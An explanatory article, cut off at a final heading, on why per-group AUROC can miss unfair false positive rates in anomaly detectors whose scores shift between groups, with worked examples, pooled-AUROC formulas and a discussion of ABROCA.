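# Per-group AUROC for anomaly detectors whose scores are not comparable across groups

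## Anomaly scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ markedly from what is normal in a dataset. Banks use it to look for fraudulent card payments, manufacturers to look for damaged parts, and medical researchers to look for disease in scans. Most detectors give each case a number, the anomaly score, and someone then has to choose a threshold, the score a case must reach to prompt action. Researchers usually grade detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the scores rank anomalies above normal cases. When the cases are people, an obvious check for unfairness is to compute the AUROC separately for women and men, or for older and younger patients, and compare the results. How useful that comparison is depends on how scores, thresholds and the ROC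 curve are related.

### Scores without a unit

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous cases. Anomaly detectors can seldom be trained this way, because anomalies are rare and varied, and some kinds have never occurred before. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual alternative, in which developers fit a model to normal data and treat departures from the model as signs of an anomaly. This method is called unsupervised because training uses no labelled anomalies. Developers rarely have data that they know to be entirely normal, so they often assume that most of their training data is normal.

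For example, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained detectors on three public collections of chest X-rays, using only images labelled "no finding" or "normal". Their main detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The network rebuilds healthy chests closely, but tends to rebuild a chest with fluid around the lung less accurately because its training included no such images. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which measures the mismatch between the input and the rebuilt image.

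The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal cases close to a central point and scores a new case by its distance from that point. Some methods work without a network and measure how far a case lies from its nearest neighbours in the data. Others estimate a probability density, which measures how common each combination of features is among normal cases, and use its negative logarithm as the score. In fraud screening, a payment of a typical amount at a typical hour in the cardholder's home town would have a high density and so a low score, while a jewellery purchase abroad at four in the morning on the same card would score high.

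None of these scores has a natural unit. A reconstruction error of 0.04 and a negative log density of 310 have no common scale, and neither is a probability that something is wrong. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) compares detectors by AUROC and error rates because raw scores are relative and not directly comparable between detectors. Even within one method, the scale is partly a convention. A developer is free to take the logarithm of a density because, as Ruff and colleagues note, this changes every value but keeps the order. A score of 7.4 therefore means little without other cases' scores from the same detector.

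### Thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into decisions, the user picks a threshold *t* and flags every case that scores *t* or more. A shared threshold is one cut-off that applies to every group. Two rates describe the result:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = P(S \ge t \mid \text{anomaly}), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = P(S \ge t \mid \text{normal}).$$

The true positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medical papers and recall in others, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that it flags. Because the TPR is computed only over anomalies and the FPR only over normal cases, neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are anomalies.

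The base rate matters to the people who review flags because it affects what share of the flags are false. Ruff and colleagues use a data set of 3,772 patient records, about 2.5% of which show a thyroid disorder. They considered missing a disorder worse than sending a healthy patient for another test, so they set their detector to tolerate many false alarms. On the test data, it caught every anomaly, with an FPR of 14.8%. At those rates, a thousand such patients would include 25 who were correctly flagged and about 144 who were falsely flagged, so roughly 85% of the flagged patients would be healthy.

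The right threshold depends on what happens when a case is flagged. Ruff and colleagues give two examples from finance. If alarms go to fraud analysts who can handle a fixed number a day, the company has to set the threshold to produce that many. If an alarm automatically puts a hold on a customer's card, the company will want to cap false alarms and get as many true alarms as it can within that cap. In both cases, it can adjust only the threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so detecting more anomalies generally means accepting more false positives.

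### A ROC curve by hand

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. We can draw an example curve from eight invented cases, three anomalous and five normal. The table lists them from highest to lowest score, with the TPR and FPR when the threshold equals each score.

| Score | True label | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | anomaly | 1/3 | 0 |
| 7.4 | normal | 1/3 | 1/5 |
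| 6.8 | anomaly | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 5.0 | normal | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 4.2 | anomaly | 1 | 2/5 |
| 3.3 | normal | 1 | 3/5 |
| 2.5 | normal | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1.9 | normal | 1 | 1 |

When the threshold is above 9.1, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts where both rates are zero. As the threshold drops, each anomaly it passes moves the curve up by 1/3, and each normal case moves it right by 1/5. The curve is a staircase that ends where both rates are 1. The area under it is made up of five columns, one for each normal case, each 1/5 wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the area is 4/5, or 0.80.

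Counting pairs gives the same AUROC without drawing the curve. Pairing each of the three anomalies with each of the five normal cases makes 15 pairs. The anomaly at 9.1 outscores all five normal cases, the one at 6.8 outscores four, and the one at 4.2 outscores three. So 12 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, which is again 0.80.

This is no coincidence. The column that belongs to a given normal case is as high as the share of anomalies that outscore it, so adding up the columns is another way of counting the correctly ordered pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, made this reading familiar in radiology: the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-diseased one. They also pointed out that the long-established Wilcoxon statistic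 estimates the same quantity. When scores can tie, a tied pair counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{anomaly}} > S_{\text{normal}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{anomaly}} = S_{\text{normal}}).$$

A detector that ranks every anomaly above every normal case has an AUROC of 1. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

### Only the order counts

Pair counting depends only on which of two scores is higher, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as adding a constant, doubling them or taking logarithms of positive scores, leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) proves that the whole ROC curve is unchanged too. If *h* is the transformation, then *h*(*S*) exceeds a threshold *r* exactly when *S* exceeds *h*⁻¹(*r*), so each threshold on the new scale flags the same cases as a threshold on the old one.

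The partner threshold differs from the original, though. Suppose the user of the eight-case detector has chosen a threshold of 5, which gives a TPR of 2/3 and an FPR of 2/5. If every score then rises by 3, perhaps because of a new scanner, and the threshold stays at 5, seven of the eight cases are at or above it. The TPR rises to 1 and the FPR doubles to 4/5, while the AUROC stays at 0.80.

The invariance also requires that every case in the calculation undergo the same transformation. If only the normal case at 5.0 gains 3 points, its score rises to 8.0, above the anomaly at 6.8. The number of correctly ordered pairs then falls to 11 and the AUROC to 0.73.

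Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, argue that the ROC curve and its area measure the *potential* predictive ability of a score because they depend only on ranks, and that judging the score's actual value in a given application requires distinctly different methods. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, similarly object that in industrial inspection an AUROC of 1.0 can accompany either a wide gap between the scores of normal cases and anomalies, where almost any threshold in the gap will work, or a gap so narrow that the right threshold is hard to hit. The thyroid detector had an AUROC of 0.992 on the test data, but nobody could have worked out from that figure that it would flag about one healthy patient in seven.

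### Why the field uses AUROC anyway

AUROC covers all thresholds, which is mostly convenient for comparing detectors because researchers don't have to choose one threshold arbitrarily. Many published detectors come without a rule for setting a threshold, and the harm done by false alarms and by missed anomalies is often unknown or changes over time.

The second advantage of the AUROC is that it does not depend on the share of anomalies in the test set. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list common benchmarks in which this share runs from 0.19% to 90%. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how much such differences can distort the F1-score, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are anomalies. On one data set they moved all the anomalies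 into the test set, cut down the number of normal cases there and picked the best threshold after the fact. For the same kind of detector, the F1-score went from 0.10 to 0.97, while the AUROC went from 0.736 to 0.737.

Fourure and colleagues conclude that the field should report the AUROC and drop the F1-score, but Hermary and colleagues observe that when normal cases vastly outnumber anomalies, many false positives raise the FPR only slightly, so the AUROC barely changes. They also scored cases at random, 100 times at each of many class ratios, and found that at the most imbalanced ratios some runs reached an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance. An AUROC computed on a small group with few anomalies could therefore also be high by chance. Ruff and colleagues, who call the AUROC the most commonly used measure in anomaly detection, suggest also reporting a precision-based measure when it is unclear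 which kind of error matters more.

### What a fairness audit asks

In a fairness audit, the detector and its threshold are given, and the auditor checks whether errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. *Predictive equality* holds when the groups have the same FPR at that threshold, and *equal opportunity* holds when they have the same TPR. A system can meet one criterion and fail the other. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports an audit of a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The FPRs for women and men were compatible with predictive equality, but the TPRs pointed to a possible breach of equal opportunity.

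For anomaly detectors, the main concern is usually the FPR. Meissen and colleagues treat predictive equality as the most relevant criterion because groups with few examples in the training data tend to get higher scores and hence more false alarms. In medicine, a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests and their costs, harm from unneeded treatment, and distress. In fraud screening, it can lead to a blocked card or an investigation. Since anomalies are rare, nearly everyone a detector screens is a normal case, so a gap in FPR affects far more people than an equal gap in TPR. Putting the FPR first is still a judgement about harms. Where missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, an auditor has good reason to look at the TPR first, and a group with high scores may even have the better TPR.

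A model's AUROC can be similar across groups while its error rates differ widely. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, all supervised classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. In one hospital's data, none of the models showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups, but 107 differed significantly in FPR at the shared threshold. In the median model, the group with the highest FPR had 12 more false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest. The typical test could only have detected an AUROC gap of about 0.08 or more, so smaller gaps may have gone undetected.

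A group's AUROC can be computed from its own scores and labels whenever it has at least one anomaly and one normal case. Meissen and colleagues write that AUROC "can not be computed for each group separately" when the groups' scores lie far apart, but the pair count doesn't use other groups' scores. The problem is how useful a group's AUROC is to someone who must apply a single threshold to everyone, and what to measure instead.

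## Why anomaly scores run higher for some groups

A detector can score one group higher than another even without data on group membership. Groups differ in how many members they have in the training data, how much those members vary, how accurately instruments measure them, and how common their typical features are. Any of these differences can raise the scores of a group's normal cases. Whether the group's AUROC also changes depends on how the scores of its anomalies change.

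### Shift and loss of separation

Take two groups of equal size with equal base rates. In group A, the scores of normal cases follow a bell curve with mean 0, and those of anomalies a bell curve with mean 2. In group B, both curves sit one point higher, at 1 and 3. All four have a standard deviation of 1. For such scores,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{anomaly}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

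where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The means are 2 points apart in both groups, so both have an AUROC of 0.92. This is a pure shift: the scores have the same shape at a different level.

Now suppose that B's normal cases still average 1 but its anomalies average only 2. The means are then 1 point apart, and this loss of separation lowers B's AUROC to 0.76. B's normal cases have the same scores in both versions, so its false positive rate at any given threshold is also the same. An auditor who looks only at normal cases therefore can't tell the two versions apart.

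Supervised models show the same distinction. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) simulated clinical risk models whose predicted risks were systematically wrong for some subgroups. The subgroups' AUROCs stayed close to the reference group's because the errors mostly kept patients in the same order. In *A4-MR* (2026), a classifier built on a pretrained brain-scan model detected Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of 0.87 in women and 0.89 in men, and 0.89 to 0.90 in three age bands. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the paper still concludes that every model it tested needs calibration for age and scanning protocol before use.

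### Too few training examples

An autoencoder learns by reducing its total reconstruction error over the training data. If a group supplies only 5% of the cases, learning that group's patterns reduces the total very little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data onto the few directions that preserve the most variation, provides a simple example. Suppose there are two features and PCA can keep only one. Group A, with 90% of the cases, varies only in the first feature, and group B varies by the same amount only in the second. PCA keeps the first, so it reconstructs A perfectly and loses everything that distinguishes one member of B from another. B's normal cases then get higher errors than A's. An unusual value of the second feature would stand out in A but may be hidden by normal variation in B, which can make B's anomalies harder to separate from its normal cases. *Identifying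 Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) describes a remedy, Fair PCA, which looks for a compression that keeps each group's error close to the lowest possible if the compression were fitted to that group alone.

A density model scores small groups higher even when it fits the data perfectly. The density of the whole population at a point is the sum, over groups, of each group's share π of the data times the density within that group. Where only group *g* has any appreciable density, the score is

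$$-\log p(x) = -\log \pi_g - \log p_g(x).$$

For a group with 5% of the data the first term is 3.00, and for one with 95% it is 0.05. So every case in the small group, normal or anomalous, scores 2.94 points more than it would in the large group, which is a pure shift. In practice, a model trained on few examples will also get the shape of *p_g* wrong, which can reduce the separation between normal and anomalous cases.

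With neighbour-based methods, a small group's normal cases score higher because its training examples lie further apart. In *d* dimensions, cutting the number of examples to a tenth multiplies the typical distance by about 10^(1/d), or 3.2 in two dimensions and 1.26 in ten. This spacing has much less effect on the distance to an anomaly far from all the examples, so the normal cases' scores move closer to the anomaly's.

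Supervised classifiers seem less sensitive to underrepresentation in the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed a disadvantaged group from the training data in steps, and the gap in true positive rates grew significantly in only two of its tests. This is probably because a classifier learns the signs of a disease, which may carry over between groups, whereas an anomaly detector has to learn what each group's normal cases look like. In the chest X-ray experiments of Meissen and colleagues, a group's results improved steadily with its share of the training data, but some gaps between groups remained when the shares were equal.

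### Variety, noise and rare attributes

A group can be well represented and still be harder to model because its normal members differ more from one another. An autoencoder of fixed size has to fit more patterns into the same short code. A density model has to spread the group's probability over a wider range of values. If ten independent, bell-shaped features each vary twice as widely, the average negative log density rises by 10 log 2, or 6.9 points, even with a perfect fit. In a neighbour-based method, the same number of examples is spread over a larger area. With all three methods, an anomaly has to be further from the group's centre to stand out.

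Measurement noise affects the scores much as natural variety does. An autoencoder can't predict random measurement error, so most of it ends up in the reconstruction error of both normal cases and anomalies. Because the size of this error varies from case to case, it also makes anomalies harder to tell from normal cases. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) point out in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* that adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian feature produces a wider Gaussian, so a density model cannot distinguish noise from natural variety. Noise also moves cases away from their nearest neighbours. Whether the cause is noise or variety matters for the remedy, because a better instrument reduces only the noise.

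Some features are correlated with group membership but unrelated to what the detector is meant to find. Ding and colleagues give the example of the "Nymwars" of 2011, when Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon, presumably fake, names. They suggest that such a rule could discriminate against people with African first names, which are highly varied. A density model that treats the name as independent of other features adds 9.2 points to the anomaly score for a name that one person in 10,000 has, against 4.6 for a name that one in 100 has. Rare names also raise the score in an autoencoder, which reconstructs them poorly, and in a neighbour-based method, where they increase the distance to every example with a different name.

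If a rare attribute adds the same amount to the score of every member of a group, the ranking within the group stays the same, and so does its AUROC. If only some members have the attribute, normal members with it can score higher than anomalous members without it, which lowers the group's AUROC.

In *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Davidson (2021) trained a Deep SVDD detector on photographs of celebrities labelled attractive and used it to detect those labelled plain. Most of the 32 faces it scored as most anomalous were men's, while the 32 it scored as most normal were mostly women's. Because the labels are judgements about looks, the example doesn't show how much of the imbalance came from the detector.

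### Changing one cause at a time

In real data, a small group may also be more varied and worse measured, which makes the causes hard to tell apart, so Ding and colleagues used simulated data. They started with two groups of 1,000 cases that had the same base rate of anomalies, either 5% or 10%. Each case had 15 features: five linked to the group, five linked to being an anomaly and five irrelevant. The anomalies formed either a tight cluster or a scatter around the normal cases. The team then changed one factor at a time in one of the groups and flagged as many cases as there were true anomalies.

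The four detectors tested were an ordinary autoencoder, FairOD, isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF). FairOD is an autoencoder with added penalties for treating groups differently. Isolation forest cuts the data at random and gives high scores to cases that it can isolate in a few cuts. LOF compares how far a case is from its neighbours with how far those neighbours are from their own neighbours.

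Removing up to 80% of a group led isolation forest and the autoencoder to flag more of that group's remaining normal cases. The effect was stronger for isolation forest because a random cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one. FairOD was robust to the removal. LOF instead flagged fewer cases in the thinned group and more normal cases in the intact one.

Their proof for LOF explains why. It keeps the groups equal in size and changes only the spacing. The expected score of a clustered anomaly works out as

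$$w + (1-w)\,\frac{\Delta}{d},$$

where *d* is the typical distance between normal cases in the group, Δ is the distance from the anomalies to the normal cases, and *w* is the number of clustered anomalies divided by the number of neighbours LOF consults. With *w* = 1/2 and Δ = 3, the score is 2 when *d* is 1, 1.25 when *d* is 2, and 1 when *d* is 3. Normal cases score about 1 throughout. So LOF doesn't give a sparse group's normal cases higher scores, but it stops distinguishing the group's anomalies from them.

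Increasing the variance of a group's features to imitate noise made little difference when the anomalies were clustered. When they were scattered, the noisier group had a higher FPR and a lower TPR with all four detectors. If the group's scores had only shifted upward, both rates would have risen, so the scores must have become worse at separating its anomalies from its normal points.

In a further test, Ding and colleagues raised the altered group's anomaly-related features by as much as eight standard deviations. This had no effect on the detectors as long as the groups were far enough apart on the group-linked features, because the altered group formed its own cluster in a new place. Shifting a group's features therefore does not necessarily shift its anomaly scores.

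The last factor was variety within a group. The team gave some members of one group features drawn from the other, which broke the first group into many small clusters. LOF flagged more and more of these clusters until it flagged nobody in the intact group. The autoencoder also produced more false alarms in the fragmented group, as did FairOD despite its penalties. Isolation forest did better because it can isolate anomalies using only the features that reveal them.

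These 2024 results come from simple, bell-shaped data, and the team tuned most of the detectors using true labels, which users rarely have. They still show that nobody can predict from the data alone which group will get the false alarms, because the same thinning of a group raised its false alarms under one detector and lowered its flag rate under another.

### Fairness methods and small groups

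Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, argue that detectors designed to be fair can also fail small groups. One of their tests mixes two collections of handwritten digits, with 7,785 images from the larger and 1,876 from the smaller. Zeros are the anomalies, and each method flags its 1,200 highest-scoring images. Their counts give these rates:

| Method | FPR, large group | FPR, small group | TPR, large group | TPR, small group |
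|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairOD (fair) | 13% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| DCFOD (fair) | 12% | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| FairSVDD (fair) | 2% | 37% | 33% | 61% |
| MCM | 1% | 41% | 27% | 72% |
| NSNMF | 1% | 41% | 22% | 83% |
| FairAD (their own) | 3% | 9% | 71% | 76% |

None of the existing fair methods flags "most normal examples" of the small group here, although the paper's abstract says they tend to. FairSVDD, Zhang and Davidson's fair version of Deep SVDD, comes closest, flagging 37%. Its row is the least certain, because the paper's averages over three runs put its overall TPR at 15%, while these counts imply 41%. FairOD and DCFOD treat the groups almost equally, but their overall AUROC is about 0.50, no better than chance.

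For MCM and NSNMF, which have no fairness component, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate are both far higher in the small group, as an upward shift in its scores would produce. Group size can't be the only reason, because NSNMF's TPR gap was still 40 percentage points when Wu and colleagues made the groups equal in size. That gap grew to 63 points at a ratio of four to one, while the gap for ReContrast, another detector, shrank from 43 points to 21 over the same range.

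The paper's own method, FairAD, gives the small group more weight in the reconstruction error and brings the two groups' internal representations closer together. It is much more accurate than the other methods, and its TPR gap, which the paper uses to measure fairness, is small. But it still flags normal cases in the small group more than three times as often as in the large one, which the TPR gap does not measure.

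### Brain scans and pretrained models

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained eight detectors on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people and applied them to 725 healthy people from a study of ageing. All eight wrongly flagged a larger share of brain tissue in men than in women, and the share rose with age. Four of the eight use features from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but they still showed these group differences. One of the four, PatchCore, stores features from healthy scans and scores new ones by their distance from the closest match.

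Frotscher and colleagues attribute the age effect to normal changes in the ageing brain. Older people were probably also under-represented in the training data, because well over half of the scans came from one study of young adults and another of childhood development. Cutting the training data to 3% barely changed the false positive rates of most detectors, but this tested the amount of data, not each group's share of it. False positive rates were generally highest on scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which the team attributes to poorer images and a lack of such scans in training.

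In tumour patients, by contrast, the overlap between the flagged area and the tumour declined with age for only one detector. This hints that scores shift with age rather than lose separation, although the result comes from different people and a different measure.

Newer detectors increasingly start from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) clusters the features of normal images and scores a new image by its distance from the clusters. If the pretrained features separate demographic groups, such a detector inherits that separation. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in the features of a chest X-ray model. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey,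 argues, but does not show experimentally, that detectors may inherit such biases and disproportionately flag normal members of some groups.

Even a carefully chosen threshold on a mixed population can leave one group with a much higher FPR than the rest. *When Does Score Fusion Help?* (2026), on detectors for camera and laser sensors, notes that guaranteeing an overall FPR of 5% gives no guarantee for any subgroup. For example, if a tenth of the normal cases belong to a group with an FPR of 32% and everyone else has an FPR of 2%, the overall rate is still 5%.

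## What a group's own AUROC measures and what it misses

A group's AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within that group. Meissen and colleagues are therefore wrong, as their claim is stated, that nobody can compute an AUROC for each group separately because one group's lowest and highest anomaly scores are likely to lie far from the other's. If a second group had the same labels and scores as the eight cases used earlier to draw a ROC curve, but with 100 added to each score, the two groups' ranges wouldn't overlap, yet both groups would have an AUROC of 0.80.

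An auditor could miscalculate a group's AUROC by testing both groups on one fixed list of thresholds that covers only the other group's range. Meissen and colleagues may have had something like this in mind. The auditor can avoid this error by using each group's own scores as the thresholds for its curve.

Meissen and colleagues plot each group's own AUROC, which they call "naive AUROC", for one of their three chest X-ray collections. As a group's share of the training data fell, its anomaly scores and false positive rate rose, but its naive AUROC did not fall to match. Adding men or older patients to the training data left every group's naive AUROC about the same or worse, including the added group's. The team treats this as a failure of the measure and proposes another, sAUROC, which takes its anomalies from the whole population. The detector could equally explain the result. Training on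 more members of a group seems to have lowered that group's scores without helping the detector tell its sick members from its healthy ones.

### One curve, two sets of thresholds

The claim makes more sense as a warning about thresholds. Just before it, Meissen and colleagues discuss the FPR at the threshold that detects a required share of anomalies, such as 95%. They argue that auditors should set this threshold on the whole population and then compute each group's FPR at it, because users often don't know who belongs to which group and so can't give each group its own threshold.

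For example, in group A from the previous section, normal cases score 0 on average and anomalies 2, while in group B the averages are 1 and 3. A threshold of 0.36 catches 95% of A's anomalies, and a threshold of 1.36 catches 95% of B's. With these separate thresholds, both groups have an FPR of 36%. A single threshold of 0.66 catches 95% of all anomalies in the two groups combined, but gives an FPR of 25% in A and 63% in B.

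The same thing happens at every point on the ROC curve, because the curve plots TPR against FPR and leaves the thresholds out. In both groups,

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(2 + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})\right),$$

so the two curves coincide and the area under each is 0.921. What differs is the threshold behind each point:

| FPR | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | TPR in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
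| 2.3% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.64 | 64% |
| 15.9% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 98% |

A shared threshold of 2 corresponds to the first row for A and the third row for B. The FPR is then 2.3% in A and 15.9% in B, and the TPR is 50% in A and 84% in B. Suppose the detector scores 10,000 people from each group, and 1% of them are anomalies. In A, it flags 50 of the 100 anomalies and about 225 normal cases. In B, it flags 84 of the 100 anomalies and about 1,570 normal cases. A flag is correct 18% of the time in A and 5% of the time in B.

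A's members are worse off if the anomaly is a treatable cancer, and B's members are worse off if a flag freezes a bank account. The AUROC of 0.921 is correct for both groups but doesn't reflect either problem.

Markus (2025) compared how well models predict hospital readmission and dementia in women and men. The AUROC did not differ between the sexes, and neither did the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. But the error rates showed distinct patterns for women and men.

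### Why the pooled AUROC is lower than both

Pooling A and B and computing a single AUROC gives 0.897, which is below the 0.921 that each group has on its own. The reason is that half of the pairs in the pooled data join an anomaly from one group to a normal case from the other. When the anomaly comes from B and the normal case from A, their means are 3 points apart, and the anomaly scores higher with probability 0.983. When the anomaly comes from A and the normal case from B, the means are only 1 point apart, and the probability is 0.760. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs, so

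$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{0.9214 + 0.9214 + 0.9831 + 0.7602}{4} = 0.8965.$$

The shift hurts the ranking of one kind of mixed pair more than it helps the other. At a distance of 2 points the detector already ranks most pairs correctly, so an extra point can't add much.

The ROC curves lead to the same result. At a threshold of 2, the pooled data have an FPR of 9.1% and a TPR of 67%, halfway between A's point and B's. Both points lie on the same curve, which bows above the straight line between them, so the halfway point falls below the curve. Each group's own curve reaches a TPR of 75% at that FPR.

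A larger shift makes the pooled figure worse and leaves the groups' own figures alone:

| Upward shift of B | Each group's own AUROC | FPR in B at threshold 2 | TPR in B at threshold 2 | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 15.9% | 84% | 0.897 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 50% | 98% | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.771 |

With an enormous shift, the pooled AUROC levels off at 0.711 because the detector still ranks half of the mixed pairs correctly. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the more general point that a model can rank well within every cluster of data and still have a poor overall AUROC because scores aren't comparable across clusters.

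It would be convenient if a pooled AUROC below every group's own were a reliable sign of a shift. Unfortunately it also depends on where the anomalies come from. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove the general rule:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} a_g\, n_h\, P\!\left(S_{\text{anomaly}}^{g} > S_{\text{normal}}^{h}\right).$$

Here *a_g* is the share of all anomalies that belong to group *g*, and *n_h* is the share of all normal cases that belong to group *h*. The groups' own AUROCs are the terms where *g* = *h*. If the base rate is 1% in A and 10% in B, with the score distributions unchanged, most anomalies come from B, the high-scoring group. Nearly half of all pairs then match an anomaly from B with a normal case from A. These pairs are easy to rank correctly, so the pooled AUROC rises to 0.944. If the base rates are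 swapped, it falls to 0.847. Each group's own AUROC is still 0.921 in both cases.

The pooled AUROC can therefore depend on how anomalies are distributed across groups, even though the AUROC's independence of the base rate makes it attractive for comparing test sets. Making anomalies rarer by the same factor in every group leaves *a_g* unchanged and, as long as anomalies are rare, barely changes *n_h*, but making them rarer in only one group can change the pooled AUROC substantially.

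In extreme cases, the pooled AUROC can look respectable even though the score is useless inside every group. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example with an artificial map. A location's x coordinate predicts where points occur with an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 within its two halves, which is no better than chance. The coordinate only helps to tell the halves apart. An anomaly detector could likewise raise its pooled AUROC by giving high scores to everyone in a group with a high base rate. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure would mistake this for skill, while the groups' own AUROCs would show the problem.

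A small group's own AUROC barely affects the pooled AUROC. The two-group version of the rule in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) weights each group's own AUROC by its share of the anomalies times its share of the normal cases. If a group has 10% of each, its AUROC gets a weight of 1%, the majority's gets 81%, and pairs with one case from each group get the other 18%. If the detector ranked the small group's cases no better than chance, the direct effect on the pooled AUROC would be less than half a percentage point.

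Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if its value for a population is a weighted average of its values in the groups. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), which deals with the effects of medical treatments, also gives a strict version, in which the measure has the same value in every group and in the population. The FPR is collapsible, since the pooled 9.1% is the average of 2.3% and 15.9%, weighted by each group's share of the normal cases. The AUROC is not collapsible, since it is 0.921 in both groups but 0.897 when they are pooled, and no weighted average of the group values gives that result. The mean of the groups' AUROCs and the AUROC of the whole test set therefore measure different things, even when the groups are the same size.

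### Comparing the groups' ROC curves

Auditors who have a ROC curve for each group usually compare the curves with each other. They can draw them on the same axes, which shows the FPRs at which one group does better, or reduce the comparison to one number. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) uses the *AUROC gap*, the largest difference between any two groups' AUROCs:

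$$\text{AUROC gap} = \max_{g,h}\,\left|\mathrm{AUROC}_g - \mathrm{AUROC}_h\right|.$$

It works for any number of groups, and the groups may overlap, so an auditor can include women, older patients and older women in the same comparison.

Two groups can have the same AUROC even when their ROC curves differ. Suppose groups C and D each have four anomalies and four normal cases. In C, three anomalies score above all the normal cases and the fourth scores below them all. In D, the order from the top is two anomalies, two normal cases, two anomalies, two normal cases. In both groups, the anomaly scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs of an anomaly and a normal case, so the AUROC is 0.75. But if the user tolerates no false positives, the detector can catch three of C's anomalies and only two of D's. If the user tolerates an FPR of 50%, it can catch all four of D's and still only three of C's.

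Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced a measure that picks up such differences, in a study of models that make predictions about students on massive open online courses. They called it ABROCA, for absolute between-ROC area:

$$\mathrm{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left|\mathrm{ROC}_g(x) - \mathrm{ROC}_h(x)\right| dx,$$

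where ROC_g(*x*) is the TPR in group *g* at an FPR of *x*. The curves for C and D are 0.25 apart all the way along, first with C ahead and then with D ahead, so ABROCA is 0.25. The absolute value stops the two halves from cancelling out. For this reason Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, consider it particularly useful when AUROCs are similar, although they also show that sampling error affects it. ABROCA is never smaller than the AUROC gap between the same two groups, and the two are equal if the curves don't cross.

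A and B have identical ROC curves, so their ABROCA is exactly 0, and no other comparison of the curves would show that the FPR at the shared threshold is seven times as high in B. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes ABROCA as covering "all possible thresholds" and takes a higher value to mean a bigger difference in the predictions for the two groups. This description is easy to misread because the integral is over FPRs, not score thresholds. At an FPR of 2.3%, ABROCA compares A at a threshold of 2 with B at a threshold of 3, a comparison that a user with one threshold never makes.

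Other measures based on ranks have the same problem. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) reports that average precision, which summarises precision across the range of TPRs, is also unchanged by any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Adding one point to every score in B is such a transformation, so average precision would also be the same in A and B if their base rates were equal.

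### When a group's own ranking is what matters

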